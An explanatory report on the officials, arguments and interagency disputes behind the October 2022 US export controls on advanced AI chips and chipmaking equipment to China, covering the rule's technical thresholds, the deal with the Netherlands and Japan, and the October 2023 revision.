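# The officials who designed the October 2022 US chip export controls on China

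## The officials and the decision to restrict chips, 2019 to mid-2022

On October 7, 2022, the US Department of Commerce barred most sales to China of chips used to train advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines that make such chips. Earlier US measures against Chinese technology had mostly targeted named companies, but this one applied to a whole country and to a technology with wide civilian uses. The idea came from a small group in President Joe Biden's White House, several of whom had published early versions of it at a Georgetown University research centre. To get it adopted, they argued for nearly two years with other departments, including the Commerce Department, whose staff had to write and enforce the rule.

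### Chips, machines and the law

Developers train an AI model by running vast numbers of calculations on thousands of specialised chips at once. Chips with smaller transistors (the switches that do the calculating) do more work for the same money and electricity, so a developer using older chips pays more and waits longer. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, found that only two firms, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea, made chips at the smallest size then in production. A factory that could make such chips cost more than $10 billion to build, and equipment could account for 80 percent of that.

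The supply of chipmaking equipment was even more concentrated, with US, Dutch and Japanese firms holding over 90 percent of the world market and Chinese firms about 2 percent. Only the Dutch company ASML made extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns. The three governments, acting together, could therefore decide where companies built advanced chip factories.

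The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, has the power to restrict such exports. It writes and enforces controls on civilian goods with military uses, and licenses their export. BIS keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that may receive controlled US technology only under licence. It can also apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates security policy across departments, cannot issue export rules, but it can put proposals to the cabinet and the president and keep pressing the departments to act.

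### What the first Trump administration had done

Biden's officials inherited these tools already in use. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List, citing alleged breaches of US sanctions on Iran. The listing hurt Huawei less than its sponsors had promised. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, told The Wire China that suppliers argued their goods were not US exports, because they were not shipped from the United States.

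The department closed that gap in 2020 by applying the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, which stopped TSMC from selling the company chips made in Taiwan. Kevin Wolf, an export control official under President Obama, said in WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* (August 2025) that this use of the rule was new. He explained that the rule had previously enforced arms controls agreed among many countries, but now covered items that were not sensitive and appeared on no control list. Wolf recalled that everybody expected the experiment to end with Huawei.

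The administration also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List. It pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from shipping an EUV machine to China, and the Dutch declined to renew the company's export licence. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, credited his predecessors for this, saying the EUV block had "pioneered" the kind of chokepoint restriction that his own team carried forward.

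### The Georgetown papers

While the Trump administration targeted individual companies, researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied the whole chip supply chain. Jason Matheny became CSET's founding director in 2019, when it started with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the effective altruism movement and concerned with risks from advanced AI. Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Ben Buchanan all worked there.

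In February 2020, Chhabra and four others published *Agile Alliances*, a report on cooperation with allies (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020). *Agile Alliances* proposed ten initiatives, most of them on matters such as data sharing and technical standards. The third was titled "Exploit hardware chokepoints". Chips were China's largest import, worth more than $260 billion a year, and China could not make leading-edge ones. The report recommended that Washington work with the Netherlands and Japan to restrict lithography machines, and with Japan to restrict the tools that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers. The stated purpose was to keep China dependent on imported AI chips. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea would then agree on the terms of sale, which presupposed that sales would continue.

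Two months later Khan and Carrick Flynn made the full argument. China planned to spend $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years, and subsidies to SMIC equalled more than 40 percent of its revenue, against roughly 1 to 3 percent for Intel, TSMC and Samsung. SMIC could already make a small number of chips about five years behind the most advanced. Khan and Flynn thought China's effort might eventually succeed, but only with imported machines. They said China would struggle to build its own because of wasteful central planning, too few experienced engineers, the complexity of the tools, and existing firms' head start.

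They therefore proposed that the three equipment-making countries refuse, as a rule, to license lithography machines able to print transistors of 45 nanometres or less. Such machines already needed licences, which were usually granted. They estimated that this policy would reduce China's share of world chipmaking capacity from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, and its share adjusted for quality from 3 to 0.2 percent. These figures assume complete success, with China losing all its capacity at 45 nanometres and below as its existing machines wear out, and are little guide to how likely that was.

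The paper also argued that the equipment makers, who stood to lose a large customer, would find buyers elsewhere. World demand for chips does not depend on where they are made, so factories that China failed to build would be built in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States, and would need the same machines.

Khan and Flynn, however, wanted democracies to keep selling China advanced chips for peaceful commercial use and to refuse only the military and the surveillance services. They argued that if foreign chips stopped coming, Chinese buyers would turn to Chinese factories and give them the customers they lacked. A year later, the Treasury was raising the same concern inside the government.

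Buchanan (2020) described machine learning as computing power running algorithms that learn from data, in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*. In a *Foreign Affairs* essay that summer, he argued that Washington was paying too much attention to data and too little to computing power. Computing power depends more visibly on physical goods than algorithms or data do, and governments know how to stop goods at a border.

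In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, called for controls on advanced chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies, in a roughly 750-page report. Matheny sat on the commission, and its research director was Chris McGuire, on loan from the State Department. The commission held that the United States could not counter its rivals' technological ambitions alone, but the administration would later find it hard to coordinate with allies.

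### Who held which post

Sullivan took office at 44, after advising Biden during his vice presidency and serving as a senior State Department official under Hillary Clinton. He said in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, an interview recorded in 2025, that he had created the NSC's technology directorate from nothing and that chip controls were among the subjects he had to drive himself. Estevez recalled Sunday afternoon calls on which Sullivan and the commerce secretary went through the fine print of a single rule.

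Chhabra ran the new directorate as senior director. He trained as a lawyer and had written speeches for a defense secretary and worked on strategic planning at the NSC, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He had no department under him, so his influence depended on persuasion and Sullivan's backing. Several former officials told WIRED that his skill and determination were central to getting the policy through, and others described him to The Wire China as one of its key architects. A former Commerce Department official said that he and his colleagues took the existing law and "stretched the rubber band as far as it could go".

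Matheny became a deputy assistant to the president, working in both the NSC and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and left in 2022. McGuire joined Chhabra's team. Together with the NSC's international economics staff, the two led the work of finding which points in the supply chain the government could block, and under what legal authority. CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire* lists him as the directorate's deputy senior director from 2022 to 2024. Khan and Buchanan also joined the White House in 2021. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan described a handful of people who arrived already convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI, while everyone else was busy with the pandemic, Afghanistan and then Ukraine. He said Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope".

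Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also led the administration's campaign for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that gave her department about $52 billion to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. Beneath her, the under secretary for industry and security heads BIS, which has two main arms. Thea Rozman Kendler, assistant secretary for export administration, oversaw rules and licences, with the career official Matthew Borman as her deputy. Matthew Axelrod, assistant secretary for export enforcement, oversaw the agents who investigate violations.

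Raimondo wanted Alan Estevez as under secretary. He had spent 36 years at the Defense Department, much of it in logistics, and had since moved to the consulting firm Deloitte, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Alan F. Estevez*. She called him on Zoom without warning in 2021. He told WIRED that he was at his dining table in a T-shirt, and that the prospect of $50 billion in chip subsidies did not impress him because he came from the Pentagon. At a January 2025 event, published as CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, he said that when he declined, Raimondo told him they would stay on the call until he agreed, which he did after about 45 minutes. He added that Ash Carter, a former defense secretary and his old mentor, called the next day, told him he was taking the job, and hung up.

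When Estevez started in April 2022, the White House had been working on its plan for more than a year. Over breakfast soon afterwards, Chhabra and Matheny told him they were planning something big and would need his help. He later admitted that he had never made a semiconductor and that hardly anyone on his team had either.

### From dependence to denial

That work began during the presidential transition and at first followed the Georgetown papers. According to The Wire China, the incoming officials had instructions to prepare controls on chipmaking equipment. Without the machines, China could not make chips to rival those of Nvidia, the US company that designs the leading AI chips, and Chinese AI developers would keep buying American chips.

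During 2021 the group decided that this was not enough, because even if China could not make the best chips, it could still buy them by the thousand and train whatever models it liked. This mattered because the group had become convinced that computing power alone could greatly advance AI. Buchanan dates his own conviction to 2020. That year Dario Amodei and colleagues, several of whom later founded the AI company Anthropic, published a paper on "scaling laws", which gave mathematical support to the idea that models improve as developers use more computing power to train them. In May the language model GPT-3 demonstrated this in practice.

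Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed thirty-three former Biden officials for the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By their account, the NSC team believed that AI capability rose exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later. The team also expected that enough older chips could do the work of newer ones. On that view, the traditional policy of selling China chips a generation or two behind the best gave away most of what it was meant to protect.

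Former officials disagree about what worried them most. Some told WIRED that they were thinking explicitly of artificial general intelligence, a system superior to humans across all intellectual fields. A few feared that a powerful system would help build its successor, so whoever built one first would keep extending their lead. Others thought about particular uses, such as automated hacking, propaganda or engineered pathogens. Still others said their concern had little to do with AI, and pointed to reports that a Chinese company may have used US software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles for the People's Liberation Army. Surveillance of Chinese citizens was another, older grievance. Estevez, who had a Pentagon background, talked about targeting, logistics, command and control, and cyberattack.

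Buchanan told ChinaTalk that when the group argued for the controls, it cited nuclear weapons and codebreaking before very powerful AI, and he maintains that the first two reasons are enough to justify the policy. That is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it doesn't explain why people pushed so hard for it in 2021.

Most of these recollections date from 2025, when people could take pride in having foreseen AI's importance, which makes them somewhat less reliable. Documents from 2020 partly support them. Buchanan was writing about computing power before he entered government, but Khan and Flynn listed surveillance, drones, codebreaking, hypersonic weapons and nuclear weapons as reasons to care about advanced chips, and did not mention general intelligence. Officials probably first considered the controls for the older military reasons, then extended them to chips that ordinary companies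 buy because of the newer fear about AI.

### The argument inside the administration

By the summer of 2021 the technology directorate had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, and the Principals Committee, the NSC's cabinet-level body, approved it. An initial plan for the controls was ready by the end of the year. According to the Carnegie Endowment, agencies broadly agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how far they should go and whether they would work. The NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department favoured strong measures. The Commerce Department, the US Trade Representative and, most vocally, the Treasury had doubts.

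Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, doubted that the United States could slow China down for long, and they asked where each side would stand once China had caught up. Their argument did not rest on trust in Beijing, since Treasury officials knew its record of stealing intellectual property and breaking its word. If Chinese AI ran on American chips, they reasoned, Washington would have leverage when the two countries negotiated over the technology. If Washington cut off the chips, Beijing would invest heavily in its own chip industry, and Chinese companies that had preferred Nvidia would have to buy from domestic suppliers. The United States could then face a China about as capable as before and no longer dependent on other countries.

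The controls would also have more immediate drawbacks. Nvidia would lose a huge and growing market, and equipment makers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research would lose Chinese factories as customers for their advanced tools. Firms elsewhere might start designing American parts out of their products to avoid future restrictions. Beijing might also retaliate against a company like Apple or withhold critical minerals. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that his staff worked through the risk of retaliation before acting, and that the controls were kept narrow partly to limit it.

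The NSC replied that Xi Jinping had already set out to replace foreign chips and software, whether or not Washington restricted them, so continued sales would not keep China dependent on foreign technology for long. In the meantime, those sales would help the Chinese military and its hackers build better models sooner. The NSC also argued that chip companies could make up lost revenue by selling to other customers, since the world had too little capacity to make advanced chips.

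Its main answer to the Treasury, though, concerned chipmaking equipment. Research at CSET and the AI commission indicated that China lacked the expertise to build advanced equipment, which relied on American technology. A chip ban would make Beijing want its own industry more, but without the equipment China could not build the factories. This also answered Khan and Flynn's 2020 objection that a chip ban would lead Chinese buyers to switch to Chinese factories, since buyers could switch only to factories able to make the chips they needed.

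Much therefore depended on whether the equipment controls would keep chipmaking machines out of China. If they did, the Treasury's worst case would not happen soon. If China could still get the machines, the chip ban would give Chinese chipmakers a protected market just as they learned to supply it. The United States could not do this alone, because some of the most important machines came from the Netherlands and Japan, which had not agreed to join the controls. The two camps were also thinking about different timescales. A delay of a few years matters a great deal if AI is about to transform military power, but rather little if the contest will last for decades.

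### Where the accounts differ

The sources disagree about the Commerce Department's position. The Carnegie Endowment groups it with the Treasury and says that Raimondo shared the more liberal view of export controls. WIRED describes a narrower dispute. Estevez told the magazine that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while his department wanted a more tailored list. He said that he and Chhabra "argued all the time" but both wanted to constrain China. The Carnegie report thanks Sullivan, Chhabra, McGuire and Adeyemo, among others, but none of the Commerce officials named here, so its account of the department may come largely from people on the other side of the debate. Estevez was not in government in 2021, and by 2025 he had good reason to play down the friction. Both accounts could be true if Raimondo had broader doubts early in the debate and Estevez, her under secretary, joined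 when only the scope of the controls remained to be settled.

The sources also disagree about when Biden decided. According to the Carnegie account, high-level deliberation delayed the plan from late 2021 until October 2022, and Biden finally sided with the NSC. The Wire China reports that he had signed off by early 2022. It also reports that at a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border, Sullivan asked why the United States should not do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. That suggests the White House had by then settled on using the foreign direct product rule against China. Biden most likely approved the principle early in 2022, and the departments spent the following months on the details. His instructions left them room to argue. He told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the chip controls, but former officials recall him saying to "go for the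 jugular" in technological competition with China generally.

It is harder to judge how much industry contributed to the delay. The Carnegie paper says that lobbying slowed the decision, and quotes an NSC official who called Nvidia's effort a "scorched-earth campaign". But it also describes officials working in relative secrecy so that China would not learn how much was coming, and The Wire China reports that the 2022 controls caught Nvidia off guard. If Nvidia did not know about the rule, it could not have campaigned very hard against it, so most of that pressure was probably aimed at the later revisions.

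By the middle of 2022 the White House had the president's approval and an under secretary at BIS to carry out the plan. Talks with the Dutch and the Japanese were moving slowly. Nvidia was preparing full production of the H100, its most powerful chip yet, and officials wanted a rule in force before Chinese companies could buy it.

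## The October 2022 rule and the agreement with the Netherlands and Japan

On August 2, 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with military exercises around the island. Within a week of her departure, almost two hundred Chinese aircraft had entered Taiwan's air defence identification zone and the People's Liberation Army had fired missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official told The Wire China that this created an "enabling environment" for the chip controls. The official denied that the controls were a response to the exercises, but said Beijing's conduct "clarified" the need to act quickly. By most accounts Biden had approved the plan months before, so the exercises probably affected its timing more than its content.

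### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

On August 26 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to send its A100 and H100 chips to China or Russia, according to a company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. The A100 powered many AI data centres, and the H100 was its successor. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its links to other chips, according to Converge Digest's *U.S. blocks shipments of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 to China, Russia* (2022). Nvidia and its rival AMD disclosed the restrictions on August 31. Nvidia warned it could lose up to $400 million in sales, Fortune (2022) reported.

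BIS had used what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) wrote that such a letter lets the agency impose a licence requirement where it sees an unacceptable risk of military use, and that BIS rarely sends one. A letter takes effect immediately and needs no published rule, so BIS could stop the H100 before it reached Chinese companies. But the letter binds only the company that receives it and does not set out the wider policy.

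In September, critics were therefore responding to only half of the plan. Like Khan and Flynn and the Treasury, they objected that Nvidia's lost customers would turn to Chinese suppliers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published that October, called the reasoning sound but said the critics had not yet seen the equipment controls.

### Sullivan's new doctrine

On September 16, at a Washington technology conference, Sullivan gave the first public account of the thinking behind the letters. In the text published by the White House, he said the United States had long followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. For technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible".

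Under a sliding scale, the limit on exports rises whenever American technology improves, so China keeps getting better chips while remaining behind. Under Sullivan's doctrine, the limit can stay where it is, so the gap grows with each new generation of chips. Estevez confirmed this reading in October, when an audience member asked whether the chip threshold would move as the most advanced chips became ordinary. He replied that the threshold was a floor and that he expected to keep it in place.

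Sullivan also said the sanctions on Russia had forced Moscow to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time, as well as prevent the spread of a technology. Three weeks later, officials gave a less ambitious purpose for the China rule.

Chhabra came close to announcing the rule on September 30. When asked about the Nvidia letters at an event that Brookings published as *Global China* (2022), he said such letters "tend to be followed by" a public rule and that the government would be able to say more soon. He explained that the restrictions combined computing power with interconnect speed because the concern was large numbers of chips working together, and mentioned large language models and weapons development.

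He also said a worthwhile control should cover technology that a rival cannot quickly copy, and should not simply hand the market to a company in another country. Controls on chipmaking equipment easily met the first condition, but would meet the second only if the Netherlands and Japan cooperated. Chhabra said he had been on the phone to a key ally at 6:30 that morning.

In a speech at Georgetown on October 12, after the rule was issued, Sullivan described the new restrictions as an application of "small yard, high fence" (White House, 2022). He said that think tanks, universities and conferences had cited the concept for years and that the administration was now implementing it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, later defined the yard as a narrow set of advanced technologies with military applications, with broader trade continuing outside it.

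### The chip test

The Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule on October 7 and published it six days later as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Citing urgency, the bureau skipped the usual public comment period before a rule takes effect and invited comments afterwards. The equipment controls took effect immediately, the limits on Americans' work on October 12, and the chip and supercomputer controls on October 21.

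Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it met two conditions. The first was a processing power score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. BIS later named this score total processing performance. Multiplying by bit length put different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, so 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers counted the same as 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip could work in several formats, the highest score counted.

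The second condition was that the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting traffic in both directions but not traffic with ordinary working memory. Chips that train a large model together must constantly pass results to one another. By requiring a fast link, BIS avoided restricting powerful chips meant for single machines, such as games consoles.

BIS evidently set the limits to cover Nvidia's A100. Nvidia rates the chip at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. Nvidia rates its links at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the limit for link speed.

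Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing power as the A100, and so the same score of 4,992, but its link speed was reduced to 400 gigabytes a second. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, the A800 needed no licence under the chip test. The H800 was a similar version of the H100, whose score is above 15,000, more than three times the limit. A slower link delays the exchange of results between chips, but each chip calculates as fast as before. Chinese developers could therefore still buy most of what the rule was meant to deny them, until BIS closed the gap a year later.

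The rule applied worldwide to chips above the threshold. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to them so that, to use Estevez's example, a factory in Taiwan that relied on American software or equipment needed a licence to make such a chip for a Chinese designer. This addressed part of September's criticism, because Chinese companies hoping to replace Nvidia could no longer have their best designs made at TSMC.

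### Supercomputers

A separate control covered supercomputers. BIS defined these as systems able to perform 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a hall ten feet high and 64 feet square. A seller who knew that a Chinese buyer was building such a machine needed a licence even for many chips below the 4,800 threshold.

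A little over 5,000 A100s would reach 100 petaflops, by Nvidia's figures. The control could therefore, in principle, also have caught a large, dense cluster of A800s, but in practice it depended on what the seller knew. At a public briefing on October 13, someone asked what to do when a Chinese organisation's computing power was public but its floor space was not. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, suggested asking BIS for guidance. She also described the threshold as covering "exascale" machines, although an exascale computer performs 1,000 petaflops, ten times the rule's limit.

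BIS also tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres and the AI company SenseTime. Licence requirements for these organisations now covered a wide range of foreign-made goods as well as American ones.

### Factories, tools and American staff

The equipment controls were meant to stop China from making the chips it could no longer buy. BIS set a threshold for each of three kinds of factory:

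| Type of chip | What it does | Factories covered |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Performs calculations | 16/14 nanometres or smaller, or any non-planar (three-dimensional) transistor design |
| DRAM | Holds data in use | 18 nanometres half-pitch (a measure of circuit spacing) or smaller |
| NAND | Stores data long term | 128 layers or more |

An American supplier needed a licence to send anything under US export jurisdiction, even a simple spare part, to a Chinese factory that it knew crossed one of these thresholds. If it did not know how advanced the factory was, it still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment and related goods. BIS also listed certain advanced tools that needed a licence for any buyer in China, and restricted parts that Chinese firms could use to build their own equipment.

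These limits were below what China could already do. SMIC had begun mass production at 14 nanometres that year, eight years after Intel. CSIS concluded that Washington was trying to push Chinese technology backwards by shutting down SMIC's 14-nanometre line and the most advanced plants of YMTC, a memory-chip maker. It also noted that Chinese companies had been stockpiling equipment because they expected such a rule.

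The restriction applied to individual factories, not whole companies, so SMIC could keep buying American tools for its older lines. Kendler told exporters to be suspicious of orders for advanced production equipment that was supposedly meant for an older plant, which left suppliers to judge what their customers intended.

The limits on "US persons" surprised industry most. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, US companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. They now needed a licence to ship, service or help supply equipment for an advanced Chinese factory, even if the equipment contained nothing American. Congress had allowed BIS to control Americans' support for weapons of mass destruction, usually when they knew what they were supporting. BIS reasoned that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers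 between civilian industry and the armed forces, made this hard to know. It therefore gave notice that work on any advanced chip line could count as support.

Many American executives and engineers in China resigned, lost their jobs or moved to other posts, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase* (2023), a summary in an international law journal. Estevez admitted in October that he did not know how many people the rule affected. He said he wanted to stop people who made decisions or worked on the production lines, not "the billing clerk".

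BIS would judge most licence applications under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless there was a special reason to approve. It would consider applications case by case for factories in China owned by companies from the United States or allied countries. TSMC and the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix received one-year licences to keep their Chinese plants supplied.

### How Kendler and Estevez defended the rule

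Kendler told exporters that the rule put Sullivan's September doctrine into effect. She stressed military uses of AI, such as faster planning and electronic warfare, and mentioned surveillance and disinformation. When someone asked how BIS defined AI, she said the controls depended on a chip's technical specifications, not on a definition of AI. That made the rule easier to apply but allowed Nvidia to comply by changing one specification.

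In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), from an event on October 27, Estevez called the rule "business as usual" for his agency, but then said it might be the most complex rule the agency had ever issued. He insisted that the aim was national security, not damage to China's economy, and pointed out that Chinese factories could still make chips for washing machines and airbags. When a questioner from the Carnegie Endowment suggested that the rule might harm China's economy more than its military, Estevez said that could be a consideration, but that national security would override it.

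Both officials called the rule narrow. It covered a narrow range of chips, but it applied to all Chinese buyers of those chips, civilian as well as military. Earlier attempts to distinguish between the two had gone badly. CSIS pointed to the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military institution. In 2015, the Obama administration barred it from buying Intel's best processors, but it kept buying them through shell companies and using them to build supercomputers.

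### Why Washington acted before its allies

The plan still depended on ASML and on Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker. BIS had used the foreign direct product rule to restrict foreign-made chips, but it left controls on most foreign-made chipmaking machines to negotiation. Without an agreement, the Dutch and Japanese companies could keep supplying China and, given time, develop substitutes for the American tools too. American firms would then have lost their Chinese customers, and the controls would not have slowed China much.

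Estevez told CNAS that the United States went ahead anyway because the rule was ready and the allies kept saying that Washington should have "skin in the game". He called restricting American companies first a "down payment". He also said that BIS had limited its list of controlled tools to about eleven that only American companies made, so no foreign competitor could immediately take those sales. He expected a deal before anyone could develop alternatives.

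This was a reasonable gamble, but once American companies had stopped selling, Dutch and Japanese ones had more to gain from delay. Lam Research was already warning of a large fall in its sales in China. Estevez said that toolmakers had told him they could accept the rule as long as their foreign competitors faced the same one.

When asked how he would persuade the allies to accept similar losses without compensation, he said that China's military development and human rights abuses threatened them too, and that Washington would share its intelligence. He also said that countries with similar controls could be exempt from the foreign direct product rule, as they had been under the sanctions on Russia. When a reporter asked whether he had threatened allies with harsher rules if they refused, he denied any coercion but would not discuss the talks in detail.

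He was more open in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. The foreign direct product rule "was always a tool that we could use", he said, and the other governments knew it. Some would have preferred Washington to use it, because they could then blame the Americans for lost sales. He also had to consider how hard he could push without damaging cooperation on other matters. So the allies negotiated knowing that the United States might impose controls on their companies anyway, even if nobody threatened this.

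### Blair House and the allied rules

Talks sped up after October. Biden received the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, on January 13, 2023, and the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, four days later. That month Sullivan hosted his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, the government's guest house, according to The Wire China. He gave them three arrows stitched together on white fabric, a reference to a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. By the end of January both countries had agreed to follow the American lead.

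In December 2022, Bloomberg reported that the Dutch were planning controls and that Japan would join the effort. The two governments had probably agreed in principle by then and settled the terms in January 2023.

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan seems to have been eager to agree. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan wanted to keep China from developing military AI, but was also plainly following the United States. He summed up Tokyo's view as "we can accept this loss but we cannot accept conflict with the United States".

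Both governments wrote their own rules. Japan's trade ministry began controlling exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment on July 23, 2023, including tools for cleaning, deposition, lithography and etching. The Dutch regulation took effect on September 1 and covered fewer products, chiefly ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines (which print circuits through a thin layer of water) and some deposition tools. Neither rule named China. Chinese factories could keep ordering many of these machines during the nearly eleven months between the start of the American controls and the Dutch regulation.

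The allied rules were also narrower. They controlled listed types of equipment, whereas BIS also restricted anything American going to an advanced Chinese factory and any help Americans gave it. A Dutch or Japanese supplier could therefore sell such a factory a machine not on its government's list, while an American competitor could not sell it a replacement part. The Wire China reports that the three governments disagreed about which companies and tools to restrict and about servicing, and that the American rules were stricter on every point. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the largest American toolmakers, complained that this put them at a disadvantage to foreign rivals.

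Servicing mattered because Chinese factories already owned many foreign machines, which need regular maintenance and spare parts. American companies could no longer maintain equipment at advanced Chinese plants, but Dutch and Japanese companies still could. In his 2026 interview, Estevez argued that the result was still "close to parity". He said stopping major repairs had mattered more than stopping routine servicing, which the Chinese could do themselves. When The Wire China asked whether the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to stop major repairs, he answered, "We put controls on major repairs, yes." Asked who "we" were, he said he meant the people working on export controls collectively, and did not name either government.

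## Revisions and enforcement, October 2023 to January 2025

Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800, which had slower links, to Chinese customers for about a year. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used H800s to train a model that by the end of 2024 rivalled Meta's on some measures. At the January 2025 CSIS event, Gregory Allen described this to Estevez as a consequence of setting the first threshold in the wrong place. Allen added that DeepSeek's chief executive had called export controls his company's biggest problem, ahead of money or staff. The controls could still be a problem for DeepSeek because it had trained the model on a chip it could no longer legally buy.

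Estevez agreed that "we had the parameter wrong", and recalled that his team had been inexperienced with chips. The CHIPS Act then brought people who had made chips into the Commerce Department, and he questioned them. He also questioned chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and model developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Some critics thought BIS was too close to industry, but he replied that he needed these conversations to understand what makes a good AI chip.

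Inexperience is a fair explanation for the original mistake, but it explains the delay in fixing it less well. The A800 was public knowledge by November 2022, yet the departments then spent months arguing about where to set the new limit.

### The dispute over the threshold

Four former officials described this argument to The Wire China. One person said the Commerce Department, under Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and that the White House and the other three agencies involved rejected the idea. Raimondo did not comment. According to the same account, she supported other measures to tighten the rule, including extending it to more countries.

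The claim about the A800 comes from a single person, but it is consistent with the Carnegie Endowment's description of Raimondo as relatively liberal on export controls. It is harder to reconcile with Estevez's account, because a department that thought the A800 had been allowed by mistake is unlikely to have proposed allowing sales of a similar chip. Commerce may have seen the technical problem but thought that fixing it completely would lose too many sales.

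A former senior Commerce official told The Wire China that Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn" and that it might have had more say over the limit if it had taken a different approach.

### The October 2023 test

BIS released the revised rule on October 17, 2023, and most of it took effect a month later. The rule dropped the condition on link speed, so Nvidia could no longer avoid the controls by slowing a chip's connections. It also added a measure called performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area.

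The Bureau of Industry and Security set these limits for data-centre chips going to China:

| Requirement | Total processing performance | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Advance notice | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Advance notice | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

After a seller gave notice, BIS and the other departments had 25 days to object. Under this test, chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres needed neither a licence nor notice if they scored below 4,800, and only advance notice if they scored higher.

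The A800's score of 4,992 was now enough to require a licence. Dropping the link-speed condition would have caught both the A800 and the H800 even without the density measure. Officials, however, told reporters that the density measure would catch the two chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*.

The density measure also helped prevent designers from avoiding the controls by splitting a chip into smaller ones that a customer could then connect. If an A800 were divided into three, each chip would score 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the original area, so its density would stay at about 6.0 and it would still need a licence.

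To stay under both limits, a company had to make a large chip that did relatively little calculating, as Nvidia did with the H20. The H20 performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under the 2,400 in the table. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have required notice at that score. Nvidia could therefore sell it in China without a licence or advance notice.

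The H20's score is only about 15 percent of the H100's, so a developer would need many more H20s to train a large model. But BIS had set no limit on memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. When a trained model answers users' questions, memory speed often matters more than calculation speed. The new test therefore made training much harder for Chinese companies but left them a good chip for running models. BIS had written the test with training in mind, and the H20 remained uncontrolled for the rest of Biden's term. Former officials told The Wire China that they would eventually have banned it.

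### More countries, and more control over tools

BIS also extended the chip controls to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It had seen reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. Most buyers in the added countries could expect to get a licence, but BIS would presume denial for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated.

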